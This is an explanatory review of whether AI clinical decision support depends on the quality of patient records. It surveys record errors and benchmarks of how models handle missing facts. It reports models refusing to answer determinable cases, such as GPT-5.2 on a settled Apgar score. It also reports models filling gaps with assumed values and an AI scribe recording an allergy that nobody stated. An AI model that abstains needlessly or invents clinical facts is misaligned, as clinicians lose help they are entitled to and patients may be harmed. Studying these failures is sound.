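# Does the safety of AI clinical decision support depend on the quality of patient records?

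## What does a clinical AI system read, and what would make a record reliable?

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician patient-specific advice, such as a diagnosis to consider or a drug to avoid. Hospitals have used simple forms of it for decades, mostly fixed rules, such as one that raises an alert when a doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient with a coded penicillin allergy. Newer systems use a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text to generate replies to prompts. In these systems, the prompt contains some or all of the patient's electronic health record (EHR), the digital file of that patient's care. An allergy rule depends on only one or two fields, but an LLM can take in years of letters, test results and prescriptions, so its output also depends on the parts that are wrong, unclear or out of date.

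Some hospitals now use LLMs this way every day. Stanford Medicine opened ChatEHR, a chat window inside the record, to about 7,000 clinicians in September 2025 (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026, *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*). Duke University's health system followed in July 2026 with a similar tool, Scout, for 8,306 eligible accounts (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*).

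### One request, step by step

Suppose a doctor wants to prescribe ibuprofen for a sore knee and asks the system whether the patient's chart contains any reason not to. The patient had a bleeding stomach ulcer nine years ago, which makes ibuprofen risky, and only one old discharge letter mentions the ulcer.

The software first fetches the record. At Stanford, the user picks the data sources and a time range, and ChatEHR assembles the matching entries. Most of them are in FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data.

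The system then has to fit the record into the LLM's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. This is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), and a long record can run to 20 million of them. ChatEHR splits such a record into chunks, sends them to the model in parallel and reassembles the answers. Other systems select parts of the record. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, compared the usual selection methods on 68 Stanford patients with a median of 400 notes each. A system can fill the context window with the most recent notes, retrieve passages that share words with the question, retrieve passages close to it in meaning, or let the model run several rounds of searches. Any of these methods can miss the ulcer letter. For 63 of the 508 test questions, the earliest supporting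 evidence lay more than 180,000 tokens back. Covering a longer period also costs more. At Duke, the median task cost $1.51 over a patient's whole history, against $0.13 over a 30-day window. Duke phased out the all-time option between May and July 2026 and replaced it with a two-year window, which would exclude an ulcer recorded nine years ago unless a newer note repeats it.

The software then adds a set of instructions to the selected text. ChatEHR's instructions require the model to answer "based solely on the notes provided" and not to fill gaps with assumptions or general medical knowledge. By contrast, in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) told gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model from August 2025, to act as an expert clinician reviewing a patient's medicines. The model had to name specific actions, such as "Stop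 diltiazem" rather than "Review cardiac medications".

The model then generates its reply. In the NHS study, this was a yes-or-no flag for whether the patient needed an intervention, a probability, a list of issues with the evidence for each, and the proposed changes. That is full decision support, whereas Scout searches and summarises but does not diagnose or recommend treatment. The difference may matter less than it seems, because a doctor who reads a summary that doesn't mention the patient's ulcer may well write the prescription.

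A reply can be flawed even when the record is good. It may contain a hallucination, which is a statement the source does not support, or an omission, which is a relevant fact in the source that the reply leaves out. Cahoon and colleagues found far more omissions than hallucinations. Their best combination of model and search method recovered 78% of the facts in the reference answers, while 99.2% of the facts in a sample of model responses were faithful to the chart. So a patient with a complete record can still get advice based on an incomplete reading of it, which makes it harder to tell afterwards whether the record or the reading was at fault.

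Finally, these systems have guardrails, which are instructions, rules, automated checks or review steps meant to stop unsafe output from reaching the patient. ChatEHR's instruction to stick to the notes is one example. Scout links every claim to the note or data point behind it, and Duke requires users to take a course of about 11 minutes before they get access. The final guardrail is the clinician. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025), a survey, defines decision support as advisory, meaning that a clinician must review the recommendation and decide. In the NHS study, however, the reviewing clinician saw the same information that the model had received. A clinician can then notice when a reply doesn't match the record, but is much less likely to notice when the record is wrong about the patient.

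None of these steps involves the model's training data. Training gives a model general knowledge, such as how ibuprofen affects the stomach, before anyone asks about a particular patient. That knowledge and the patient's chart can each be wrong independently of the other. In three NHS cases, the model misdescribed Monomil XL, a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate, once as containing clopidogrel, once as a calcium channel blocker and once as an opioid. Better charts would not have prevented these errors. Flawed training data is also a serious problem, but the question of record quality concerns the chart the model reads at the time of a decision.

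### What records are for

Part of that chart is structured data, meaning entries in fixed fields or codes, such as laboratory values, prescriptions and diagnosis codes. The rest is mostly clinical notes, free text written by or for a clinician about the patient. Notes record details that the fields have no place for, such as why a drug was stopped or what the patient wants. Çinar-Koraş, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Clinical Information Extraction with Agentic RAG*, cite a study of a large primary care database in which only 13% of the clinical concepts in notes had a counterpart in the coded fields. The NHS system read only codes because the data export contained no notes.

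Clinicians write records to look after patients, but also to get paid and to protect themselves. "A good note is one that meets billing requirements; no more, no less!" an attending surgeon says in *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery*. Another interview extract describes a note template with a separate entry for the skin examination, because otherwise the examination "doesn't count". Since 1995, American payers have tied reimbursement to the number of documented elements, according to *It’s time to change our documentation philosophy*. Clinicians can also lengthen notes with almost no effort by copying and pasting. In one collection of over 26,000 notes, physicians had entered only 18% of the text themselves.

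The habit also exists outside the United States. Dutch physicians in *Enhancing Standardized and Structured Recording by Elderly Care Physicians* record their time to secure funding, and one admitted to writing down a lot "just in case". Automatic drafting does not remove the pressure. The clinicians in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* edited AI-written drafts to add detail for billing and legal protection.

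In 1991 Johan van der Lei proposed, as the first law of medical informatics, that data "shall be used only for the purpose for which they were collected". Peek and Rodrigues (2018), in *Three controversies in health data science*, give arguments for and against this law. In one study that they cite, some primary care physicians updated the problem list (the running list of a patient's diagnoses) in 5% of visits and others in 60%, so a reader who does not know which physician kept the list can infer little from a missing diagnosis. The argument against the law is that routine records describe the patients whom doctors actually treat, including the many with several diseases whom clinical trials tend to exclude.

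Their argument is about research. Using the data for decision support is easier to justify, since it serves the care of the same patient. But a decision support system lacks the background knowledge of the colleagues for whom the notes were written. Çinar-Koraş and colleagues make this point about their own hospital, University Medicine Essen, where clinicians use institutional knowledge to interpret sparse documentation and AI systems do not have that knowledge.

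### Five properties and three defects

A record reliable enough for a clinical AI system would be correct, complete, current, consistent and traceable to its source. *A basic model for assessing primary health care electronic medical record data* quotes Hogan and Wagner's standard definitions of correctness and completeness. Correctness is the proportion of recorded observations that represent the true state of the world, so listing an ulcer the patient never had makes a chart less correct. Completeness is the proportion of observations made about the world that were recorded, so a chart is incomplete if it omits an ulcer a doctor found.

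That definition of completeness is a safety problem because it counts only observations that somebody made. If nobody ever asked about ulcers, the chart can still count as fully complete, but it cannot support the ibuprofen decision. For decision support, a complete record must contain the facts the decision depends on, so the same chart may be complete for one prescription and incomplete for another.

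*Electronic Health Record Data Quality and Performance Assessments*, a review by Penev, Buchanan and colleagues (2024), defines a record as current if it represents the patient's state at the time that matters. A record is consistent if its parts agree with one another, for instance if the prescriptions fit the diagnoses. A consistent record can still be wrong, as when a false diagnosis is copied into twenty notes.

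Such lists less often include traceability, the ability to find out who recorded something, when and in which document. A 2013 review summarised in *An automated data cleaning method for Electronic Health Records* included plausibility instead, meaning that a value is biologically possible. Plausibility mainly helps to spot incorrect entries, while traceability lets a reader decide between entries that conflict. At Essen, the export named an author for 1.9% of documents, and the date the system assigned to a document matched the date in its text at most 58.8% of the time.

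Three defects do most of the work in the argument about safety.

- An ambiguous entry is one that a reader can reasonably take in more than one way. A woman in the NHS study had prescriptions for ramipril 2.5 mg and ramipril 1.25 mg at once, which could be an accidental duplicate or a deliberate dose of 3.75 mg.
- Discordant documentation means two or more parts of one patient's record that cannot all be true. Penev and colleagues give the example of a chart that times the removal of a breathing tube before its insertion.
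- A missing constraint is an unrecorded fact that would have ruled out or changed an action, such as an allergy, kidney failure or a palliative goal of care. The ulcer would be one if the old letter had never reached the chart.

The ramipril entries were correct, since the patient was meant to have 3.75 mg and no single tablet provides that dose. A British pharmacist would probably not have paused over them. Ambiguity depends on the reader as well as the record, so a hospital could score well on all five properties and still have many ambiguous entries. Few hospitals would score that well, though. In studies cited by Penev and colleagues, the completeness of EHR values ranged from 60% to 100%.

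### Three positions

People who agree that records are poor disagree about the consequences. Dover (2026) takes the bluntest view in *Clinical Data Fidelity*, that bad records make any system unsafe, whatever its model or guardrails. He argues that human oversight can catch a model's mistake but "cannot correct when the data itself has already drifted from reality". Brent Dover is chief executive of Carta Healthcare, which sells software and services for extracting data from patient records, so he has a commercial interest in this argument.

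The first lesson Çinar-Koraş and colleagues draw from Essen is that clinical data quality "falls far short of what AI systems require". They suspect the cause is an infrastructure built for billing. Yet their own system eventually worked despite a good deal of bad labelling. Their first design filtered documents by date, category and hospital visit, and it failed because those labels were unreliable. They replaced it with a model that searches by content, and physicians who checked 7,326 extracted values for a lymphoma registry accepted 96.5% of them. Acceptance was lower for dates (84.3%) and for tables such as treatment timelines (79.8%), and filling in a registry is easier than advising on treatment.

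A more careful view holds that record quality sets a ceiling, which a given model may or may not reach. Chowdhury, Jahan and colleagues (2026), in *The Ceiling Is in the Channel*, state it mathematically for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome. They measure balanced accuracy, the average of two shares: patients with the outcome whom the model correctly identifies, and patients without it whom the model correctly clears. The best possible value is

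½ × (1 + κ)

where κ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the recorded data of the two groups differ. If the two groups' data are distributed identically, κ is 0 and the best possible model does no better than a coin toss. If their data never overlap, κ is 1 and perfect prediction is possible. Nothing in the formula refers to the model. Whatever a real model loses below the ceiling is its "learner gap", and only that part can a better model win back.

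For 99,343 hospital stays of patients with diabetes, the estimated accuracy ceiling for predicting readmission was 0.6225, and the best model reached 0.6223. The ceiling rose from 0.5753 with administrative variables alone to 0.6206 when clinical variables were added. The estimate comes from fitted models and was still rising slowly as the models were trained on more data, so the true ceiling may be somewhat higher. The bigger limitation is that these were statistical predictors, not LLMs giving advice. The accuracy ceiling also doesn't strictly limit safety, because a system that refers doubtful cases to a clinician could be safe without being especially accurate.

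Normand and colleagues argue that the model's reasoning matters more than its knowledge and, by implication, more than the state of the chart. They attribute 153 of the 178 failures they found to poor handling of context and 25 to factual error. The ramipril case is good evidence for their view, because the model advised stopping the 1.25 mg tablet even though they had told it in its instructions that doctors often combine prescriptions to reach a dose.

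Other tests had similar results. *LiveMedBench* (2026) audited the worst-scoring answers from six models and attributed 35% to 48% of errors to neglect of the patient's context. Among the leading models, it attributed at most 8% to gaps in knowledge, though another LLM wrote the error descriptions. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), 32 LLMs worked through 20 complex blood cancer cases and had to request the information they wanted. The best reached 68.1% accuracy, and the share of the available data that a model asked for predicted its score better than any other single factor.

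The same case can often be read as a failure of the model or a gap in the record. One of the NHS patients was a frail 80-year-old woman with heart failure and kidney disease who had come off aspirin, a statin, an ACE inhibitor and a beta blocker nine months earlier. The model recommended restarting all four. Normand and colleagues class this as a failure to fit guidelines to the patient, and the chart did record her frailty. But they also concede that the coded data did not include her goals of care, which Dover could fairly call a missing constraint. Someone would have to add those goals to her chart and run the same model again to find out which explanation is right.

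## How often are patient records wrong, contradictory or incomplete?

*Prevalence and types of errors in the electronic health record* (Kharko, Hägglund and colleagues, 2025), a published plan for a systematic review, describes the frequency of record errors as unknown. The researchers' preliminary search found few studies with numbers, and those studies counted errors so differently that the researchers ruled out pooling the results.

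Kharko and colleagues count both incorrect information and missing relevant information. They exclude errors of clinical judgement, such as diagnosing a heart attack as acid reflux. That makes sense for a study of documentation, but an AI system that reads the chart would still start from the wrong diagnosis. Most of the figures below also exclude such errors.

### What patients find in their own notes

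For *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (2020), Bell, Delbanco and colleagues surveyed patients at three American health systems between June and October 2017. Of the 22,889 respondents who had read at least one visit note in the past year, 21.1% had found something they thought was a mistake, not counting typos. Of those, 42% called the mistake serious and 10% very serious.

The researchers could classify 356 descriptions of very serious mistakes. The most common mistakes were in diagnoses (98), medical history (85) and medicines or allergies (50). One patient found an infusion dose that was wrong by a factor of ten. Another was advised to end a pregnancy based on a gestational sac measurement of 25 mm with no visible embryo, then saw that the ultrasound report gave the measurement as 2.5 mm.

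The 21.1% is the share of patients who reported a mistake, not the share of notes that contained one. It rose with the number of notes read, from 9.9% among patients who had read one note to 27% among those who had read four or more. Patients who worked in health care reported mistakes more often than other patients (31% against 19%), which suggests that lay readers miss some. But the figure could also be too high, because only 22% of the patients invited responded, and those with a complaint may have been more likely to do so.

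Other surveys give very different rates. In *Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information* (2021), 12.4% of 210 patients had found errors in their records. In *Patients' Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors* (2022), 17.8% of 445 had. The highest figure comes from *Experiences from patients in mental healthcare accessing their electronic health records* (2024), a survey of 6,157 people in four countries, where 47.9% reported errors and 35.5% reported missing information. The share reporting errors ranged from 21% in Estonia to 51% in Sweden. Such large differences probably depend as much on who responds and what they consider a mistake as on the records themselves.

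Patients are also better judges of some entries than of others. They are well placed to correct an entry about which foot is affected, as one did in a comment quoted in *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records* (2026): "It's the left foot, not the right". But in 24 of the very serious reports in the American survey, the patient denied that something the clinician had documented, such as an explanation of a treatment's risks, had been said or done, and no one can settle such a disagreement from the chart.

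### Copied text

Copying can keep an error in a chart long after someone first made it. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) analysed 104 million notes and found that 50.1% of the words duplicated earlier documentation. About half of the duplicated text came from the same author's earlier notes and the rest from other people's. Duplicated text can still be correct, as when a clinician copies an accurate surgical history into a new note.

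Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, studied copied text in notes from one intensive care unit in Portland, Oregon. Between 2017 and 2022, the copied share of notes by residents (doctors in specialist training) rose from 42% to 56%, while the share they typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%. A reviewer compared the copied passages in 173 residents' notes from 2022 with the orders, laboratory results, imaging reports and medication records of the previous 24 hours. The reviewer found 521 errors, and 86% of the notes had at least one.

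In 320 cases the copied text left out something that had happened, such as a course of antibiotics. In 143 it contradicted the other records, and in 58 it was out of date. One note included "No new imaging", copied from two days earlier, although the patient had undergone two imaging studies in the past day.

The 86% figure calls for some caution because only one reviewer checked the notes, with the typed and templated text masked. A drug missing from the copied plan could have appeared in a typed line of the same note. Nobody checked the typed text for comparison. Notes with a larger copied share had more out-of-date statements, though the correlation was weak (0.22), and they did not have more errors of the other two kinds. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that these notes were unreliable than that copying was the cause.

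Still, the reviewer could identify these errors only because the chart contained better evidence elsewhere. An LLM could do the same only if it receives the orders and medication records along with the notes. Copying makes errors harder to identify with or without those records. Cahoon and colleagues point out that notes mix findings from the current visit with earlier ones, which makes it hard to tell when a finding was observed. The Portland notes also predate the wide use of AI scribes, software that drafts notes from the audio of a consultation and introduces errors of its own.

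### Medicines and allergies

A patient's chart often doesn't show which medicines they actually take. *Discrepancies in prescribed medications* (Bosch-Lenders, Stoffers and colleagues, 2026) covers 751 Dutch patients aged 60 or over whose pharmacy records listed five or more long-term medicines. Nurses visited them at home, without the practice's medication list, and recorded what they said they were taking. The researchers then compared each patient's account with the general practitioner's and pharmacist's lists.

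The three lists differed on 21.8% of medicines. Patients took eight prescribed medicines on average, so 71.9% of them had at least one difference between their lists. About a third of the differences were in dosage, and another third involved medicines that only the patient mentioned. Heart and circulation drugs had the lowest rate of differences (15.2%), and creams and other topical treatments had the highest (49.8%). The comparison left out medicines bought over the counter, which 61% of the patients used. Nine of those patients were taking anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen.

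The nurses made these visits between 2010 and 2012, and record systems have changed since. But a more recent study, *Discrepancies in Electronic Medical Prescriptions Found in a Hospital Emergency Department* (2024), found that the electronic prescription record matched what patients actually used in only 35.5% of cases.

A medication list can accurately record what a doctor prescribed and still be wrong about what the patient takes. What the patient takes matters more when checking for drug interactions, but AI tools rarely have access to that information. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation* (2026), a review of AI for compiling and comparing medication lists, found just two studies in which a system flagged discrepancies, and only one of them used information entered by patients.

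An allergy recorded in one system may be missing from another. In *Discrepancies and Quality of Medication Allergy Documentation*, Bakor and Ramírez (2026) checked the records of 223 patients with a drug allergy on record in 2022 at La Paz University Hospital in Madrid. The hospital and the region's primary care clinics use separate systems that do not synchronise allergies automatically. The allergy was only in the hospital system for 94 patients and only in the primary care system for 36. Another five had it only in free text, where it may not trigger an alert. Both systems listed an allergy for the remaining 88, but for 12 of those the drugs were entirely different. The two systems therefore agreed at least in part for 76 patients, about a third.

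Bakor and Ramírez also report that the systems agreed less often than chance would predict. This is largely because the sample excluded, by design, patients with no allergy recorded in either system, on whom the two would have agreed. But the records did have real gaps. One patient went into anaphylactic shock after receiving amoxicillin because nobody had entered the allergy in the electronic record, so no alert appeared.

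Records can also list allergies that patients don't have. According to European guidelines that Bakor and Ramírez cite, a substantial proportion of recorded antibiotic allergies have no evidence of a true allergy. A system that treats such a label as a true allergy will steer the doctor away from the best antibiotic. The chart often gives little help in telling true allergies from false ones, since the severity of the reaction was unknown for more than 90% of the Madrid patients.

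### Problem lists and mixed-up patients

Most errors in problem lists are omissions. In *Current state of electronic problems lists in primary care*, Nair, Bekker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 103 studies and found that incomplete and outdated lists remain common. They cite research in which 30% to 50% of relevant chronic conditions were missing. Old problems also stay on the lists. In a study they summarise of 517 visits to a children's trauma service, staff mostly added problems and seldom marked one as resolved.

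*Accuracy of the electronic health record's problem list in describing multimorbidity* (2022) compared the problem lists of emergency patients with heart failure against a review of their full charts. For the ten most common conditions, the lists included between 28.6% (obesity) and 80.8% of the cases that the chart review found. They omitted about half of the depression cases. But when a condition was listed, the patient nearly always had it (88% to 100% of entries were correct).

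A missing entry was much less reliable, especially for uncomplicated high blood pressure. According to the chart review, two-thirds of the patients whose list omitted the condition had it. An AI system that treats the list as complete would miss the condition in most of those patients.

Lists are incomplete partly because clinicians give up on those they don't trust. *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention* (2023) cites earlier interviews in which clinicians said they had stopped updating incomplete lists out of frustration, which made the lists worse and discouraged colleagues.

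Mix-ups between patients' records seem to be much rarer, but there is little good data. In the survey by Bell and colleagues, 23 of the 356 very serious reports were about notes that described the wrong person. That is roughly one note reader in a thousand, not counting mix-ups that the patient considered less serious or never noticed. Swiss physicians described 65 incidents of this general kind in the survey *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use* (2026), which gives no rate. In one incident, someone had uploaded a consent form for an operation to another patient's file.

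A more common problem is one patient having two records. *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* (2026) cites estimates that 5% to 10% of hospital records are duplicates, mostly because of human error at registration. Each record may be accurate but lack information that staff entered in the other.

### Comparing notes with tables

Most of these studies look at one kind of entry, but *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared whole notes with the structured data from the same hospital stay. It used 105 notes from MIMIC-III, a version of MIMIC, the public, de-identified collection of intensive-care and hospital records from Boston.

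To build Kwon and colleagues' EHR-ReasonCon dataset, eight trained annotators picked out each statement in the notes that could have a counterpart in 14 tables of laboratory results, prescriptions, vital signs, diagnosis codes and similar data. Two annotators worked on each note independently and then settled their differences, with physicians helping with difficult judgements. Before conferring, they had given the same label to 88.8% of the statements that both had picked out.

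Many of the comparisons required interpretation. If a note mentioned "anemia on admission", the annotators looked for a low haemoglobin value between the day before admission and the day after. If it described a patient as free of fever on days 3 to 5 and feverish from day 6, they checked the temperature readings across all those days. They marked a statement as inconsistent if any detail conflicted with the tables, or if the tables had no record to support it.

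| Type of note | Notes | Statements | Unsupported | Share unsupported | Of these, no record in the tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 38 | 3,497 | 1,456 | 41.6% | 50.1% |
| Physician note | 33 | 2,841 | 453 | 15.9% | 41.2% |
| Nursing note | 34 | 1,704 | 286 | 16.8% | 57.5% |
| All | 105 | 8,042 | 2,195 | 27.3% | 48.7% |

Discharge summaries were by far the worst, perhaps because doctors write them at the end of a stay and have to reconstruct what happened. That is unfortunate, because they go to whoever treats the patient next.

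But an unsupported statement may still be true. In almost half the cases, the tables had no matching record, possibly because the tables themselves were incomplete. For instance, a nurse might write in a note that a patient's pain had eased but not enter a new pain score. The note would be right, and a system that read only structured data would miss the change.

The other half, about 1,130 statements or 14% of the total, conflicted with the tables. In each case the statement, the table or both must be wrong, but the comparison can't show which. Half of the mismatched details were times, and 30.5% were values such as a dose or a test result.

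Some of the conflicts over times are probably trivial. *EHRCon* (2024), an earlier and simpler dataset that several of the same researchers built from MIMIC-III, contains 1,168 inconsistencies. About a third are one-hour differences between note and table, possibly caused by the software. A one-hour difference could matter a good deal for a drug given every four hours, though it rarely matters in a summary of last year's admission.

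Kwon and colleagues also excluded past medical history and future plans, because the tables cover only the current stay. They therefore did not check entries like the ulcer from nine years ago, on which the ibuprofen decision depended. Their 105 notes, all from one hospital's records, are also a small basis for estimating a general rate.

### Can an LLM do the checking?

Annotating notes this way is far too slow for routine use, so Kwon and colleagues built an LLM-based checker, EHR-Inspector, that follows the same steps. It splits the note into passages and converts phrases like "postoperative day 3" into dates. It then lists the statements that the tables could confirm and drops those about the past or the future. Finally, it searches the tables for evidence and labels each remaining statement as consistent or inconsistent.

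The checker did best with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. It found and correctly labelled 73% to 80% of the annotators' statements (recall), depending on the type of note, and it correctly labelled about 72% of the statements it picked out (precision). Smaller models did far worse. Recall was only 28% to 30% with gpt-oss-20b, a smaller version of the model in the NHS study. MedGemma 27B, which Google specialised for medicine, reached 29% to 50%, with precision below 50%. Newer models would probably do better.

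These scores are less informative than they look because they count correct labels for both consistent and inconsistent statements. In the dataset, 73% of the statements were consistent, so a checker that found every statement and labeled them all consistent would score about 73% on both measures while catching no contradictions. Kwon and colleagues do not report separately how many of the inconsistent statements EHR-Inspector caught, which is what a hospital would most want to know.

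The scoring was also lenient. A second LLM judged the answers and accepted a label that differed from the annotators' if the reasoning was sensible. In one example from its instructions, the annotators find no slow heartbeat under "heart rhythm" and mark the statement inconsistent, while the checker finds one under "heart rate" and marks the statement consistent. The judge is told to accept the checker's label, which is reasonable but means that two opposite labels can both count as right. Under strict scoring, recall fell to 65–73% and precision to 63–66%.

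Kwon and colleagues then examined 100 errors from each model. The most common error in every model was stopping the search too early. A consistency checker that does this can report that a record doesn't exist when it just hasn't found it.

### Disagreement and error

Almost every figure in this section is a count of disagreements between a patient and a note, a note and a table, or two hospital systems. To count errors, a researcher needs to know what is true of the patient, and the chart is usually the only evidence left. The NHS researchers also had this problem, because they could not use the medication reviews coded in their records as ground truth.

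Counting disagreements can exaggerate the problem, as with the one-hour differences, but it can also miss errors, because copies of a false diagnosis all agree with one another. In EHR-ReasonCon, the annotators checked discharge diagnoses only against billing codes, because hospitals typically write both for insurance claims. Agreement between the two is therefore weak evidence that the patient has the disease.

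The Dutch home visits come closest to checking records against an independent source, but even they relied on what patients said. A nurse had to visit each of 751 people to check one part of the record, and nobody has done anything similar for whole charts.

Missing constraints are the hardest defect to count, because comparing records can't reveal a fact that nobody wrote down. The Madrid study could include only patients whose allergy was on record by the time the researchers looked. If the patient who went into shock had never received amoxicillin, the study would probably not have counted that allergy.

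## What does a model do when a decisive fact is missing?

Researchers can't count the constraints missing from real charts, but they can write a patient case, delete a decisive fact and test whether the model detects the omission. Since they know what they deleted, they also know the right answer, even when it is that the remaining information is insufficient to decide.

### What an empty field means

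An empty allergy field can mean that the patient has no allergies, that nobody asked, or that the answer is in another system, as it was for some of the Madrid patients.

Record systems can distinguish a patient with no known allergies from one whose allergy status is unknown. *Representing Allergies*, a developer guide from the health software company Medplum, lists three states to record separately: known allergies, a patient's confirmation that there are none, and unknown status. In FHIR, the data format behind ChatEHR, an empty list can include a code for why it is empty, according to SMART Health IT's *How does FHIR express uncertainty and negation?* But someone has to enter the reason, and not every system works that way. Oracle's developer page *AllergyIntolerance* explains that its hospital record system has a code for "no known allergies" but indicates "not asked" by returning nothing.

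Text from such a system gives an LLM no allergy entry, and the LLM needs information about the convention to interpret this as "not asked" rather than "none". The software that builds the prompt can also omit information that is in the record. With a two-year window like Duke's, it may leave out a five-year-old letter about a bad reaction to penicillin.

A missing fact that should rule out a treatment is dangerous because the advice still looks sound. Metformin is a standard drug for type 2 diabetes but can be dangerous for people with severe kidney failure. If a chart lists the diabetes but contains no kidney test, recommending metformin follows the guidelines and fits everything in the chart, yet is wrong for a patient whose kidneys have failed. This kind of error sent a Madrid patient into shock from amoxicillin, and it may also have occurred with the NHS patient whose goals of care were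 missing from the coded data.

A model can also do harm by filling a gap with a problem the patient may not have. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of AI scribes, describes a consultation about chest pain in which the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible. The scribe recorded a definite aspirin allergy, which could lead clinicians to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

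### Which gaps matter

Many missing facts do no harm because they wouldn't change the decision. For example, the CHADS2 score estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat). It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for a previous stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk, which is a reason to prescribe a blood thinner. If a patient already has 2 points from other factors, finding out whether they have diabetes wouldn't change that.

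*When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) compares two patients. One is 80 and has heart failure, and the other three items in the risk score are unknown. This patient already has 2 points and could have up to 6, so the risk is high in any case. The other patient has high blood pressure but no heart failure or diabetes, and the age and stroke history are unknown. The score is 1 if this patient is under 75 and has never had a stroke, and 4 if the patient is 75 or older and has had one, so nobody can tell from these facts whether the risk is high.

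The same group's earlier *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) states the general rule. Let S_min be the lowest total that the known facts allow, S_max the highest, and T the threshold. A case is determinable if

S_min ≥ T or S_max < T

and undeterminable if S_min < T ≤ S_max. For the 80-year-old, S_min is 2 and T is 2, which settles the matter. For the other patient, the range from 1 to 4 straddles the threshold.

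Determinable cases are a problem for Dover's view that bad records make any system unsafe, because a system can still answer the question about the 80-year-old correctly when the chart lacks three of the five facts. Undeterminable cases support the idea of a ceiling. Even a better model can't infer the second patient's age from a chart that omits it, so its best possible output is a statement that the age matters, or a request for the age if the system allows questions.

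About half of all cases may be of this second kind. *Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) applied the same reasoning to 584 published case reports and five clinical calculators, and found that only 52% of the reports contained enough information to settle the patient's category. The share ranged from 90% for a rule used to exclude blood clots in the lung to 13% for HEART, a score for chest pain. These figures are approximate because an LLM extracted the facts from the reports and made some mistakes.

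The rule works only with a complete list of the facts that count. CHADS2 provides one for stroke risk, but not for the decision to prescribe blood thinners that usually follows. The 80-year-old is certainly at high risk of stroke, but a bleeding ulcer nine years ago might be a reason to avoid blood thinners, and CHADS2 has no item for ulcers. Few treatment decisions come with a full list of everything that could rule them out, so tests built on scores are easier than real treatment decisions.

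### Guessing instead of abstaining

Even so, LLMs did badly on them. *ClinDet-Bench* uses 94 short cases that a physician wrote based on 16 scoring systems. Eight models had to say whether a patient met a criterion, or answer "Unable to determine." Of the cases, 32 included every item, 30 lacked some items but gave enough information for a yes or no, and 32 did not give enough. Each model first had to explain the scoring systems and was tested only on those it explained correctly, so its errors can't be due to not knowing the rules.

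The basic prompt asked only for a verdict. A second prompt told the model to think step by step. A third, cautious prompt added a plea to choose "Unable to determine" when unsure, on the grounds that the user would be "imprisoned and fined" for mistakes.

| Model | Complete, basic prompt | Undeterminable, basic | Undeterminable, cautious | Determinable, basic | Determinable, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
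| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 11% | 57% | 85% | 85% |
| o3-pro | 100% | 34% | 47% | 97% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 57% | 70% | 82% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 43% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97% | 57% | 77% | 93% | 93% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% | 64% | 86% | 81% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96% | 32% | 43% | 89% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 62% | 69% | 80% | 72% |

With complete information, accuracy was between 93% and 100%. When a decisive fact was missing, GPT-5.2 with the basic prompt was right in only 3 of 28 cases, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 17 of 30. The charts were equally incomplete for every model, so the differences between models come from how they handled the gaps.

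The cautious prompt helped every model. For GPT-5.2, though, the whole improvement came from thinking step by step, not from the plea for caution. The researchers left most settings at their defaults, so some models may have done little reasoning until prompted to.

Watanabe and colleagues overstate the trade-off when they conclude that reducing premature answers "inevitably increases unnecessary abstention". Accuracy on determinable cases and accuracy on undeterminable cases did tend to move in opposite directions across models and prompts (a correlation of −0.45). But only Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 lost accuracy on determinable cases when given the cautious prompt instead of the basic one. Gemini 3 Pro improved from 43% to 67% on undeterminable cases while getting every determinable case right.

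However, models do sometimes abstain needlessly. In one case, the description of a newborn left out muscle tone, but the other items already added up to 7 points on the Apgar score, which rates a baby's condition after birth. A score of 7 or more is normal and muscle tone can only add points, so the result was normal either way. GPT-5.2 still answered that it could not determine the result because one item was missing.

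Asking the models to check their own answers in a separate session did not help. Gemini 3 Pro approved 29 of the 30 answers it gave to the undeterminable cases with the basic prompt, but only 13 of those 29 were right. Claude Opus 4.5 was more critical. With the step-by-step prompt, it rejected ten of its 30 answers, but all ten were correct.

Multiple-choice tests have produced similar results. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) found that an explicit option to abstain made models safer, while larger models and more advanced prompts brought little improvement. But in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026), models rarely took that option, even when the researchers hid the question. Multiple-choice questions resemble an exam, where a wrong guess often carries no penalty, so the format may exaggerate how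 rarely models abstain.

### Why assume that the patient is fine?

The most common error in *ClinDet-Bench* was imputation, filling in a missing fact with an assumed value. It accounted for 102 of the 125 wrong answers the models gave with the step-by-step prompt. In another 18, the model abstained or chose the more severe verdict only because something was missing.

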